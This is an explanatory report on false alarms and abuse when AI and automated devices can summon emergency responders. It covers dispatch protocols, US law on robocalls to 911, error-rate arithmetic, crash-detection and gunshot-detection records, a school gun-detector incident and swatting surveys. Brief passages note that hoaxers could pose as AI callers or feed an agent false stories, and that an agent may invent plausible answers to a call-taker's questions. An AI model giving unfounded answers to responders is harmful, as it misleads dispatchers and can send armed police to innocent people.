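# False alarms and abuse when AI systems can summon emergency responders

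## How emergency calls are handled and how AI can start one

An emergency communications centre answers calls to numbers such as 911 in the United States or 999 in the United Kingdom, and sends police, ambulances or fire crews. The term in American rules is "public safety answering point". People still dial most of these calls, but software now starts some. A watch that detects a hard fall can dial the emergency number itself, the company behind a chatbot can report a user to police, and an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a phone line) can contact the authorities directly. An escalation is any step by which an AI system or its operator brings in an outside person or service.

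An AI system may summon responders where nobody needs them or fail to send an alert in a real emergency. At worst, a false alarm brings armed officers to a home that a hoaxer picked out. When emergency services decide whether to believe a report, they habitually assume that the caller is human.

### From ring to dispatch

In the United Kingdom, an agent at a call-handling centre owned by the telecoms company BT answers with "emergency, which service?" and transfers the caller to one of 142 local control rooms, depending on the caller's location. There were 37.7 million calls in 2024, 52% of them for police and 45% for ambulances, according to the UK government's guidance page *999 and 112*. American calls normally go straight to a local centre. The call-taker there verifies the location, identifies the type of emergency and decides which teams to notify, according to consumer guidance from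 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*, from the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), a US professional body, sets a target of answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds.

Call handling starts with the caller's location, which determines which centre receives the call. A landline has a fixed address in a database. Older networks route mobile calls by the cell tower that picked up the signal, and NENA's *The Next Generation 9-1-1 Guide for 9-1-1 Authorities* (2020) explains that this tower may be a considerable distance from the caller or across a jurisdictional line. The call then reaches a neighbouring centre, which has to transfer it. Newer networks can route calls by the phone's own position if the carrier supplies it in time. Crews need more than a position on a map, however. Since 2018, US law has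 called for a "dispatchable location", which *Dispatchable Location Requirements* (2020) describes as a street address plus any other details needed to find the person, such as a floor or room number.

The call-taker also asks for a callback number in case the line drops or a frightened caller hangs up. The call-taker then asks questions, and the answers determine which responders go and how quickly.

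### A medical script and a police one

The Medical Priority Dispatch System, widely used in English-speaking countries, uses software to show call-takers a fixed script, which removes most improvisation from the questioning. The caller's answers determine a code. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) describes this code as a number from 1 to 33 for the main complaint, followed by a letter from A to E for severity, where E is the most severe. Code 6D, for example, means breathing problems with severe distress, and the recommended response is an ambulance with lights and sirens.

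The response to a call about chest pain can depend on one answer, such as whether the patient is clammy, which only somebody in the room can give. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), who work for the organisation that maintains the protocol, give an example in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*. A patient of 35 or over who has chest pain, breathes normally and has no other symptoms gets code 10-C-3, for which the generic response is a single advanced ambulance driving at normal speed. If the same patient is also clammy, changing colour or not alert, or has had a heart attack before, the code moves up to the 10-D group and the crew comes with sirens.

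Each ambulance service then decides how to respond to each code. In the region around Quebec City, which Nicoletta and colleagues studied, the codes map onto local priorities. P0 covers immediate threats to life such as cardiac arrest, P1 covers heart attacks and strokes, and P3 covers urgent but stable cases. P4 and P7 are for patients who can wait, and crews may not use sirens for them.

Police calls rely more on local procedure. *Managing Swatting in Your Center*, a poster for emergency centres from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives an example. Swatting is a hoax report of grave violence made to send armed police to a victim. The poster suggests that call-takers also ask the caller's full name, where the call is coming from, why the caller did not dial 911 directly, and why there is no background noise. Call-takers should repeat questions, because a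 made-up story tends to change. Warning signs include a call on an administrative line, a caller ID that is missing or all zeros, a single call about an incident that many people should have noticed, and a caller who seems to be reading from a script. Centres can also keep contact details and a code word for likely targets.

Call-takers using the medical script assume the caller is honest and ask how serious the emergency is. The police script also includes questions to check whether the incident is real.

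### Why centres send help before they are sure

Even that poster, which is meant to catch hoaxes, includes the instruction that "any incoming call should be treated as legitimate until proven otherwise". This is because sending too little help, or sending it too late (under-triage), can kill the patient, while sending more or faster help than the situation needed (over-triage) ties up crews. The call-taker has to tell the cases apart by telephone alone.

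*Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, a study of Norwegian emergency calls, says that ambulance systems generally accept some over-triage for this reason. It cites work by Andersen and colleagues on patients who died on the day of an emergency call that the centre had not classed as acute. None of the deaths was definitely preventable, but 12% might have been prevented if the centre had treated the call as acute.

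The price of this caution is high. Nicoletta and colleagues compared the priority given on the phone with the paramedics' own assessment for 96,099 dispatches between 2021 and 2023:

| Priority on the phone | Dispatches | Unstable or potentially unstable on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | 2,970 | 49% |
| P1 | 36,278 | 32.5% |
| P3 | 36,641 | 14.1% |
| P4 | 8,879 | 6.3% |
| P7 | 11,331 | 4.7% |

The first three levels count as urgent. Paramedics found a stable patient in 57,484 (75.7%) of the 75,889 urgent dispatches. Among the 20,210 non-urgent dispatches, 5.4% of patients were unstable or potentially unstable. A Swiss centre had similar rates, with 78% over-triage and 4.6% under-triage, according to *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*. That paper also notes that American surgeons recommend 30–50% over-triage and 5–10% under-triage for trauma care in the field,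 but that there are no agreed figures for dispatch. A Finnish study, *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, likewise found that dispatchers overestimate urgency far more often than they underestimate it.

Scott and colleagues dispute the word "over-triage" here. They argue that a patient with chest pain needs a prompt assessment whatever it finds, so a reassuring result does not make the dispatch an error. They also object to grouping different priority levels together as "urgent". The table partly supports them, since the share of unstable patients falls at every step from P0 to P7, as it should if the codes track risk. But their objection does not eliminate the waste, since over-triage was still 66.2% when Nicoletta and colleagues left out P3, the most mixed group.

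The Quebec region also shows that reducing one error can increase the other. In June 2023, the province's experts raised the urgency of 102 codes and lowered it for 24. Over the same months of each year, under-triage fell from 5.5% in 2022 to 4.7% in 2023, while over-triage rose from 75.1% to 77.7%.

Comparing these figures with the error rate of an AI system requires care. The Quebec data exclude 30,971 calls that ended in a cancellation or a refusal of transport, so every patient in them went to hospital. Even a call for a stable patient involves a patient, while a watch that dials 911 from inside a gym bag creates a call with none. Over-triage for psychiatric problems exceeded 90%, but the paramedics' criteria for instability are mostly physical signs such as blood pressure and pulse, so a suicidal person with normal readings could easily count as stable.

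### Four routes from an AI system to a responder

AI can start a response in four main ways, and each takes something different away from the call-taker.

| Route | Someone to question | Number to ring back | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device dials directly | The wearer or driver, if able to speak | The device or its paired phone, which may go unanswered | A position, often with no floor or flat |
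| A sensor alerts a staffed monitoring company | A company operator who is somewhere else | The company, and usually the customer | The one on the customer's account |
| A chatbot company refers a user | Company staff who have read the conversation | The company; often nothing for the user | Account details or a guess from the internet connection |
| An agent acts by itself | Software, or nobody if the report is an email or web form | An internet number, or none | Whatever the agent has read or inferred |

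Devices that call emergency services automatically are already common. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* reported in 2025 that US regulators had approved a Google smartwatch feature that alerts emergency services when the wearer's pulse stops, and some Apple phones and watches call after a suspected fall or crash. In Britain, cars placed 146,619 "eCalls" in 2024, either after a collision or when someone inside pressed a button. These made up roughly one in 260 emergency calls. When nobody speaks on the line, the call-taker cannot tell by listening whether a device's wearer is unconscious or the room is empty.

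When a monitoring company is involved, an alarm or camera sends a signal to an operator, who looks at it, perhaps phones the building, and then calls the police or an ambulance. Of the four routes, this one usually gives the emergency centre the most reliable address, because the sensor is fixed in place. But the call-taker gets the information second-hand, and a remote operator cannot say, for example, whether anyone is breathing.

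In the chatbot route, software flags a conversation, staff review it, and the company refers the case to police. The referral may lead to a welfare check, a visit to see whether the person is safe. A former dispatcher writing for Police1, a news site for police, writes that a chat service often has no address fit for dispatch. A location inferred from the internet connection can be wrong if the user is on hotel Wi-Fi, a borrowed device or a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from. The account may have only a throwaway email address and no phone number. The writer also worries about software that mistakes dark humour or song lyrics for a suicide note. One partial remedy in the article is a safety profile that users set up in advance, with a verified phone number and home address to pass on if they agree. Dispatchers would then have an address and a number to call back, at least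 for people who enrol.

The same article says that general chatbots cannot call or text 911. That is true of a chat window with no outside tools, but an agent with a phone line, an email account or a web browser might be able to contact responders. It would first have to find the right centre. Emergency networks route calls by the caller's location, and the location of an agent running in a data centre doesn't show where the emergency is. The agent would probably have to look up a police department's ordinary number, or use email or a web form, where a call-taker would have nobody to question.

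An honest agent would then look a lot like a hoaxer. It might call an administrative line from an unfamiliar number, be the only caller to report the incident, have no background noise and give a lot of information at once. Each of these is on CISA's list of warning signs or prompts one of its questions, so a call-taker who followed the guidance well would have good reason to doubt a true report. If centres instead learned to excuse those signs in AI callers, swatters could pose as AI callers to avoid suspicion. Longer questioning wouldn't help much. An agent can keep answering for as long as the call-taker likes, but it can draw only on what it has read. If asked a scripted question, such as whether the patient is clammy, it may give a plausible answer without any evidence.

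### Rules on automated emergency calls

US federal law has restricted machine-made calls to emergency lines since the 1990s, though it was aimed mainly at telemarketing. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* makes it unlawful to call any emergency line, including 911, with an automatic dialling system or an artificial or prerecorded voice. It exempts calls made for emergency purposes and calls the recipient has expressly agreed to beforehand. A recipient can sue for actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the award if the violation was wilful.

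The statute defines an automatic dialling system as equipment that can generate telephone numbers at random or in sequence and dial them. This excludes a watch that only dials 911 and an agent that looks up one number and calls it. But the FCC confirmed in a February 2024 ruling that AI-generated voices fall under the statute's voice restriction, so an agent that speaks to a 911 centre in a synthetic voice breaks the law unless an exception applies.

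The emergency exception plainly applies in a real emergency, but less clearly to a false alarm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Delivery restrictions* defines emergency purposes as calls "made necessary" by a situation affecting consumers' health and safety. On its face, this definition depends on the situation rather than on what the caller sincerely believed, so a well-meant call about a non-existent emergency may not qualify. In September 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* proposed further rules for AI calls, but the definitions in force in July 2026 still did not include one for an AI-generated call.

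An emergency call centre can put its numbers on a do-not-call registry, and operators of autodialling equipment may then call or text those numbers only for an emergency purpose. Phone companies may block many kinds of suspected robocall, but they may not block an emergency call to 911, so the call-taker has to do the filtering.

Some states go further. Alabama 911 Board's *Section 11-98-10* bans connecting a device that calls 911 services "without human initiation" and plays a prerecorded message. The Arkansas Code's *Automatic alerting devices* contains a similar ban. The drafters seem to have had in mind old burglar alarms that played a taped message, and it is doubtful whether an AI voice that composes its answers during the call counts as prerecorded. Illinois State Police's *Electronic Communication Devices* avoids that problem by prohibiting automatic alarms and diallers that cause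 a 911 call, whatever they play, unless the law specifically authorises them. None of these state provisions mentions an email to a police department or a report typed into its website.

### Counting the errors

Four terms describe how well an escalating system performs. A false positive is an escalation when there is no emergency. A missed case is a real emergency that the system does not escalate. The base rate is the share of monitored people or events that involve a real emergency, and the positive predictive value is the share of escalations that turn out to involve one.

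Suppose a system monitors 100,000 people for a month and 100 of them have a real emergency, a base rate of 0.1%. The system raises an alert for 90 of those 100 people and for 1% of the other 99,900, which makes 999 false positives. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are real, so its positive predictive value is 8.3%, even though it raised no alert for 99% of the people who were safe. If the same system monitored another 100,000 people with ten times as many emergencies, its positive predictive value would rise to about 48%.

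Human call-takers also raise many false alarms when the condition they are looking for is rare. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, includes one study of cardiac arrest and another of stroke. In both, dispatch correctly ruled out the condition in 98.6% of the calls that did not involve it. The share of real cases caught was also similar, at 75.9% for cardiac arrest and 67.8% for stroke. Yet 26.8% of suspected cardiac arrests were real, compared with only 9.4% of suspected strokes. These figures imply that cardiac arrest made up about seven calls in a thousand in the first study and stroke about two in a thousand in the second, a difference that explains nearly all of the gap.

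A system's operator can adjust the escalation threshold, the estimated probability of a real emergency above which the system acts. Raising it leads to fewer false alarms but more missed emergencies. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error causes.

This arithmetic describes accidental false alarms, such as when a dropped phone triggers a sensor or a joke triggers a classifier. Deliberate hoaxes follow different statistics, because the 1% rate in the example applies only to people who are not trying to trigger the system. Someone who wants armed police at a victim's door will write whatever is most likely to trigger an alert, and that alert may score higher than most alerts about real emergencies. Raising the threshold therefore removes many accidental alarms but may leave the hoaxes in place.

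The law does not consistently separate false alarms from abuse. Pennsylvania's definition of a false alarm, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers any activation of an alarm device to which an agency responds when no emergency has occurred, whatever the cause. Alabama's statute allows penalties for making a false alarm and, separately, for "knowingly reporting false information". It is hard to decide who knowingly reported false information when a person lies to an AI agent and the agent makes the call. The agent relays the story with nothing to indicate that it is false, and a call-taker who repeats questions to check whether the account changes may get the same answers every time.

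## Records from devices that already call for help

Emergency communications centres have answered automated calls from devices for years, and some have counted how many were for real emergencies. The best-known problems began in September 2022, when Apple released Crash Detection with the iPhone 14 and that year's Apple Watches.

### Phones that detect a crash

Crash Detection combines readings from a gyroscope, GPS, the microphone, a barometer and a motion sensor that can register very large forces. In a severe car crash, the speed drops abruptly, the force spikes, the microphone picks up a bang, and the cabin pressure jumps as the airbags inflate. When the readings fit that pattern, the device sounds an alarm and shows an option to cancel. If the user does not respond within 20 seconds, it calls the emergency number (MacRumors, 2023). It then plays the call-taker a repeating recorded message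 saying that the owner has been in a severe crash and giving a latitude and longitude with a search radius.

This countdown-and-cancel design treats a failure to cancel as a sign of injury. That is reasonable in a car, where an unhurt driver will normally hear the alarm and have the phone within reach, but much less so when the phone is zipped inside a ski jacket or its owner is still strapped into a roller coaster.

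The first reports involved roller coasters. The emergency call centre in Warren County, Ohio, received 12 calls in three weeks from iPhones whose owners were riding a coaster at the Kings Island park, according to the University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022), a summary of a local television report. Jess Kropczynski, who teaches information technology at the university, said the feature that placed the calls had detected what it was designed to detect.

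After the ski season opened, The Colorado Sun, a local news outlet, reported that Pitkin County's centre was getting 15 to 20 automated calls a day from four ski areas. Other counts appeared in MacRumors (2022), in Entrepreneur and in Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

| Centre | Period | Automated or false calls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren County, Ohio | 18 September to 9 October 2022 | 12 | University of Cincinnati |
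| Summit County, Colorado | One weekend, December 2022 | 71 | MacRumors |
| Summit County, Colorado | One week, mid-January 2023 | 185 | Entrepreneur |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | Winter 2022–23 | 15 to 20 a day | The Colorado Sun |
| Cook County, Minnesota | From 1 December | 155 | Fox Business |

These centres are small, with Cook County home to about 5,600 residents and Summit County's 185 calls described by Entrepreneur as twice the centre's normal weekly total. "We are absolutely diverting essential resources away from people who need it," Trina Dummer, Summit County's interim director, told KUNC (2023), a Colorado radio station. Centres answer calls in the order they arrive, so false calls delay the real ones behind them, as iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* pointed out.

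iMore reported that none of Pitkin County's automated calls had turned out to be a real emergency on the slopes, a positive predictive value of zero. The low base rate of crashes explains this better than any fault in the sensors. On a motorway, a violent jolt followed by a sudden stop is often a car crash. Ski slopes have no car crashes, but hundreds of people fall on them every day, and a few of those falls will produce similar readings. A detector that performs well on roads can therefore fail completely when its owner takes it somewhere else.

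Apple revised the software several times. It released iOS 16.1.2 in November 2022 with unspecified "Crash Detection optimizations", but Summit County's weekend of 71 calls came after that update. Pitkin County's director said Apple had promised a fix for early 2023, and Apple later told Entrepreneur that recent updates had reduced mistaken detections and that more updates were coming. Some ski resorts put up signs asking visitors to update their devices or turn the feature off, according to Android Authority's *Apple's Crash Detection is flooding 911 dispatchers with false alarms* (2023).

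The updates' effect on false calls is hard to judge because Apple has not published a rate from before or after them. A county's count also depends on the snow, the number of visitors and how many of them have newer phones, so even a large drop between two winters would be weak evidence that the updates worked.

Dispatchers told Android Authority that they very rarely saw false crash alerts from skiers' Android devices. Some Google phones had offered crash detection since 2019, so it may be possible to build a detector that skiers seldom set off. The difference could also be that fewer skiers had Google's detector turned on, because owners had to enable it, while Apple's was on by default.

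The feature also reports real crashes. In October 2022, police in Lincoln, Nebraska, said an iPhone had alerted them to a car that had hit a tree. The call was correct and fast, but all six people in the car died. This is a reason to be careful about counting every true alert as a rescue.

### Falls and lost pulses

Since 2018, Apple's watches have been able to call for help after a hard fall. Skiers set that feature off too, but The Colorado Sun described only a "slow trickle" of calls. A difference in design probably explains much of this. The watch calls automatically only if the wearer stays still for about a minute after a fall and then lets a further countdown run out. A skier who gets up and carries on therefore prevents the call without having to notice an alarm. But a badly hurt person waits longer for help, and an injured person who keeps moving may get no automatic call at all.

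The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported in 2019 that police had found a 67-year-old man bleeding on his bathroom floor at night, with several fractures in his face, after his watch sent a fall alert. Rescues like this show that the feature can work, but estimating what share of calls is real also requires a count of the false calls made over the same period.

Much better figures exist for Google's loss-of-pulse feature, which also gives the wearer a chance to respond before it calls. In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a consumer smartwatch*, Shah and colleagues (2025) had people wear the watch in daily life and recorded one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 years of use. To measure missed cases, they cut off the blood flow to volunteers' arms so that the pulse at the wrist disappeared. The watch detected 67% of these simulated cardiac arrests.

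One false call in nearly 22 years is negligible for a single wearer, but the burden on an emergency service depends on how many people wear the watch. A million wearers would generate about 46,000 false calls a year, or 126 a day. Roughly one American in a thousand has a cardiac arrest outside hospital each year, so the same million people would have about 1,000 arrests, and the watch would detect about 670 if it performed as well as it did in the laboratory. About 1.4% of its calls would then be for actual cardiac arrests. Wearers are probably younger and healthier than average, which would lower that percentage.

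That may still be worth it. Few people survive a cardiac arrest that nobody sees, and for those 670 people the watch might be the only thing that detects it. The study also shows that a maker can measure its false-call rate before release, though Google is an exception in having done so.

In 2023, dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, received more than 300 accidental 911 alerts in one weekend, according to Route Fifty. That total doesn't separate automatic detections from accidental button presses on phones, which would need a different remedy.

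### Cars that call for themselves

Since 2018, European Union law has required new car models to have eCall, a system that dials 112, the European emergency number. It first sends a short data message with the car's position, its direction of travel and the time, then opens a voice line to the cabin.

Two features make eCall easier to handle than a phone. The detector is fixed to the car, so activities such as skiing can't set it off. The data message also indicates whether the crash sensors or a person started the call, so a centre can judge a silent call after an airbag deployment differently from one after a button press. A child playing with the button or a driver who mistakes it for another control can still cause a false alarm.

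Britain had 146,619 eCalls in 2024, while police there record about 100,000 injury collisions a year. Two cars in the same crash can each place a call, but many older cars do not have the system, so a good part of the total must have come from minor bumps, breakdowns, witnesses reporting someone else's accident, and accidental presses. The total alone does not show how many calls came from each source, and a witness who presses the button to report a real crash should not count as a false positive.

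The evidence for eCall's benefits is mostly forecasts. Before the mandate, the European Commission predicted that eCall would cut response times by 40% in towns and 50% in the countryside, and reduce road deaths by at least 4%. These figures are estimates of how much a faster response should help, not counts of people who survived because their car made the call.

### Silence from a person who is asleep

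Every countdown needs somebody to answer it. A 2026 robot prototype shows clearly what happens when a healthy person can't. Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, built an emergency system for older people around a four-legged robot, with a camera and microphone to look for signs of trouble. The software adds up whatever signs are active:

R = min(1, 0.55F + 0.35L + 0.25E + 0.50V)

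F is 1 if the camera has detected a fall, L if the person has been lying down for five seconds, E if their eyes have been closed for five seconds, and V if the microphone has picked up a phrase such as "I cannot get up". Each is otherwise 0. A score of 0.50 or more starts a safety check, in which the robot asks "Are you okay?" and waits 60 seconds at a score of 0.50, 40 at 0.70 and 20 at 0.90. New evidence can make the deadline earlier but not later. The check ends if the person says "okay" or presses a button. If the deadline passes, the robot sounds an alarm and can send messages to chosen contacts. The prototype does not call emergency services.

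Lying down scores only 0.35 and closed eyes only 0.25, both below the cut-off. But a separate rule starts a 60-second check for either sign alone, presumably because an unconscious person might show nothing else. The same is true of a person taking a nap. Meng and colleagues recognised this and kept the full 60 seconds when both signs appear together, since that combination fits sleep. Once a person has dismissed a sign, the software also ignores it until it clears, so that one long rest causes only one check. If somebody sleeps through the question, however, the system still declares an emergency after 60 seconds.

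The researchers ran 105 automated trials and 25 staged ones, and the system followed its rules in all of them. In ten of the staged trials, a researcher lay down or closed their eyes and did nothing more, and each time the system went into emergency mode after 60 seconds, as its rules required. A person taking a nap would show the same signs. One researcher performed every staged trial, and the team did not test ordinary activities that should not lead to an alert, so the false-alarm rate in a real home is unknown.

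A longer countdown would not solve this, because people sleep for hours and an unconscious person cannot wait that long. A minute without movement is informative when a watch has just registered a hard fall, but it is normal for somebody on a sofa. Meng and colleagues suggest considering the time of day and whether the person is on a bed, and repeating the question before escalating. Sounding the loud alarm before sending any messages would probably also wake most sleepers.

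### Microphones that listen for gunfire

False alarms from phones and watches mostly waste time. Systems that detect guns or gunfire bring armed officers who expect to meet somebody dangerous.

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector, uses microphones on rooftops and poles. When several of them pick up a bang, software classifies the sound and estimates its location from the differences in arrival time. A company employee then listens to the recording and either dismisses it or sends an alert to police, usually within about a minute. A person has therefore reviewed every alert police receive, but without seeing the street.

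Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed the city's use of ShotSpotter in a 2021 report. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts that the company had confirmed as probable gunshots. Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Chicago has since ended its contract. New York City's comptroller similarly reported in 2024 that officers had confirmed a shooting in only 8% to 20% of alerts in the months the auditors sampled. In June 2023, officers confirmed shootings in 122 of 940 alerts and spent about 427 hours on the rest.

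The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%. Its figure and the auditors' figures can all be arithmetically correct because they count different things. The company counted an alert as wrong when a police customer reported the mistake, but officers who find an empty street have little reason to file a report. The auditors counted an alert as confirmed only when officers found something, but a gunman can leave before police arrive, casings are easy to miss in the dark, and a revolver does not eject any. The true share of alerts caused by gunfire must lie between the two, and neither method can narrow the range further. The auditors' figure is more useful for judging the drawbacks of sending armed police, since it shows how often officers found something to act on when they arrived.

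An alert can also change how officers treat the people they find. The Chicago inspector general found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone there. In January 2024, Chicago officers responding to a ShotSpotter alert fired at, but missed, a young person who had been setting off fireworks, according to the city's police oversight agency.

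### Cameras that look for guns

Gun-detection software searches security camera video for objects shaped like firearms. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school systems used it and six more were considering it. The software can detect only weapons in a camera's view. The study notes that no weapon detector is fully accurate, that alerts for harmless objects are "not uncommon", and that a person has to check every alert. Some vendors sell that check as an optional extra.

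Baltimore County Public Schools has used a gun-detection system from Omnilert, a Virginia company, since 2023. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software flags an object and scores how likely it is to be a gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff then review alerts above a set score and send school security staff any that still look like a threat. The security staff decide whether to involve police.

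Maryland's education inspector general found in a November 2025 investigation that the monitoring stage had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to police. If both percentages apply to the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools, and fewer than four required a call to police.

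A lawsuit against the company claims, based on this, that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software did not necessarily misidentify a gun every time. That is a fair correction about the software, but it matters less to whether police should be sent, because a school that had called them for every forwarded alert would have done so unnecessarily at least 99 times in 100.

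Evidence from other schools is thinner. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), an article in the security trade press, reports that an AI system in one district identified six real firearms. Finding six guns is a real benefit, but an error rate can't be calculated without the number of false alerts and missed guns. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School turned off Wi-AI, a different detector it was helping to train, because the detector kept flagging everyday items.

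### The Kenwood High School case

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating Doritos, and told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that he put the empty bag in his pocket. Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand as a gun. The lawsuit alleges that the software assigned a probability of 90%.

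Omnilert's own reviewers checked the alert first and mistakenly forwarded it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the school system's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison had looked at the images and correctly cancelled it. Under the school system's procedure, the matter should have ended there.

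But the alert had gone to many more people than the three who decided on it. The inspector general found that fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department, the Banner reported. The school system said Kenwood's principal was on the distribution list "for awareness purposes". She opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image of the student's hand. The inspector general found that zooming in this way on a phone could cause a user to miss the text announcing the cancellation.

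At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal contacted the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The lawsuit alleges that she sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. It was after school hours, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description didn't mention that the report came from a software alert, so it gave no one a reason to check whether the alert had been cancelled.

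According to the students' complaint, as reported in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered Allen and three friends to their knees, handcuffed and searched all four, and found no weapon. One officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert", so at least one knew where the report had come from, but according to the complaint none had seen the cancellation. Another thanked the boys "for not running away". Early news coverage, such as Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, had described only Allen in handcuffs.

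The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police informed her that they had cleared the grounds. She had also tried to reach the safety staff. Her call was reasonable given what she believed, because a principal who thinks a student outside has a gun, and who cannot reach the security office, ought to call the police.

The failure therefore lay mainly in how the system passed on decisions. Three people had the authority to cancel the alert, but anyone else who received it could still summon police by telephone after it was cancelled. The alert also included a vivid image, while the cancellation was one more text message. Maryland's school safety centre describes sending alerts to several people as redundancy, so that somebody will follow up if others don't. This protects against a missed gun, but it also gives a false alert more chances to reach police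 unless the correction spreads as reliably as the alert.

The school system responded mainly with training, which helps only if people remember it when they are frightened. It promised annual reminders about which notifications call for action, and told administrators to contact its safety directors with any concerns. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app, where everyone would see the alert in the same format. *Omnilert Litigation*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes that cancellations go automatically into the dispatch system, that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers be told when a call started with an AI alert. The group represents the students and wants to win their case, but its proposal fits the timeline well. Anyone at the precinct who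 had checked the alert's status at 7:17 would have found that the school system had cancelled it eleven minutes earlier.

Accounts differ on what triggered the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand and said that the system had not detected "a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". Omnilert has maintained that the system worked as designed because it found a possible threat and passed it to people for review. That is accurate, but a vendor's definition of success may not include what happens to the person on camera.

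The students are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it considers objects and movement rather than race. But software that never uses race could still make more mistakes with darker skin or in poor light, and only error rates broken down by group could show whether this software does. The grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called police about white students, which the finding does not address.

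The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and an order barring the use of such systems until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has yet ruled on their allegations.

### What dispatch records leave out

A dispatch record starts with a call, so it cannot contain an emergency that a device missed. Finding those cases requires matching dispatch records with a second source, such as hospital admissions or crash reports. Lawsuits sometimes identify individual cases. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running and failed to detect the shooter's handgun before the first shots. No court has tested that claim. If it is true, Omnilert's alert log would have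 no entry for the missed detection.

A reduction in false alarms is hard to judge without a count of missed emergencies. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) presents software that screens alerts from patients monitored at home. The paper cites older studies in which 74% to 99% of alarms from patient monitors needed no action, and reports that the software correctly suppressed 82 of 98 simulated false alarms. But all 98 scenarios were designed to be false alarms, and a program that suppressed every alert would have scored 98 out of 98. The result therefore doesn't show how many real emergencies the software would suppress.

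The published counts also come from places with a reason to complain. Ski counties made the news because their call volumes jumped, while a city dispatch centre that received a few automated calls a day, some of them real, was not newsworthy. Pitkin County's count of zero real emergencies is good evidence about how the feature performs on ski slopes, but it is weak evidence about roads, where the makers meant the feature to work. Few centres publish a separate count of automated calls, so it is hard to check the estimate, cited in a 2025 Route Fifty article, that connected devices and AI assistants would generate a third of emergency calls by 2026.

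Makers hold much of the missing information. Apple could in principle learn how often the countdown starts and how often users cancel it, at least from those who agree to share data, but a dispatch centre receives only the calls that get through. Without the number of cancelled countdowns, nobody outside the company can tell whether 20 seconds stops nearly all false alarms or only half. A gun-detection vendor likewise knows each object's score and what its reviewers decided. Those records could show whether a score of 90% means that nine in ten such objects are guns. Baltimore County's figures suggest that it does not, but they cannot prove it because they combine alerts with high and low scores.

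## Surveys and court records of hoax emergency calls

Unlike the accidental false alarms from watches, phones and school cameras, swatting is deliberate. An AI system that can summon police may give hoaxers a new way to do it. So far they have mostly used the telephone, and surveys and court records of those calls show whom they target, what happens to the victims and how long a caller can continue before being arrested.

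### How common swatting is

No American agency publishes a complete count of swatting calls. The best recent figures come from a survey in the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). Motorola Solutions, which sells call-handling systems to emergency centres, founded the alliance to share information about threats. The alliance ran the survey with the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO), a professional body for emergency-centre staff. Between 4 December 2025 and 30 January 2026, 766 APCO members and industry contacts responded.

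| Swatting incidents in the past year | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 8.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 473 | 61.7% |
| 6 to 10 | 100 | 13.1% |
| More than 10 | 68 | 8.9% |
| Unable to track | 60 | 7.8% |

Of the respondents, 641 (84%) had dealt with at least one incident. Counting the lowest number in each band gives a minimum of 1,821 incidents (473 × 1 + 100 × 6 + 68 × 11), assuming every response came from a different centre. But the organisers surveyed individuals, so two supervisors at the same centre could both have reported the same hoax.

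People who have handled a hoax are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about hoaxes. The United States has roughly 6,000 emergency communications centres. About 11% of them were affected if none of the centres that didn't respond had an incident, and about 84% if those centres resemble the respondents. The survey cannot narrow that range. It also cannot support the report's mention of a "statistical surge", because it covers one year and, as the alliance acknowledges, does not measure change over time.

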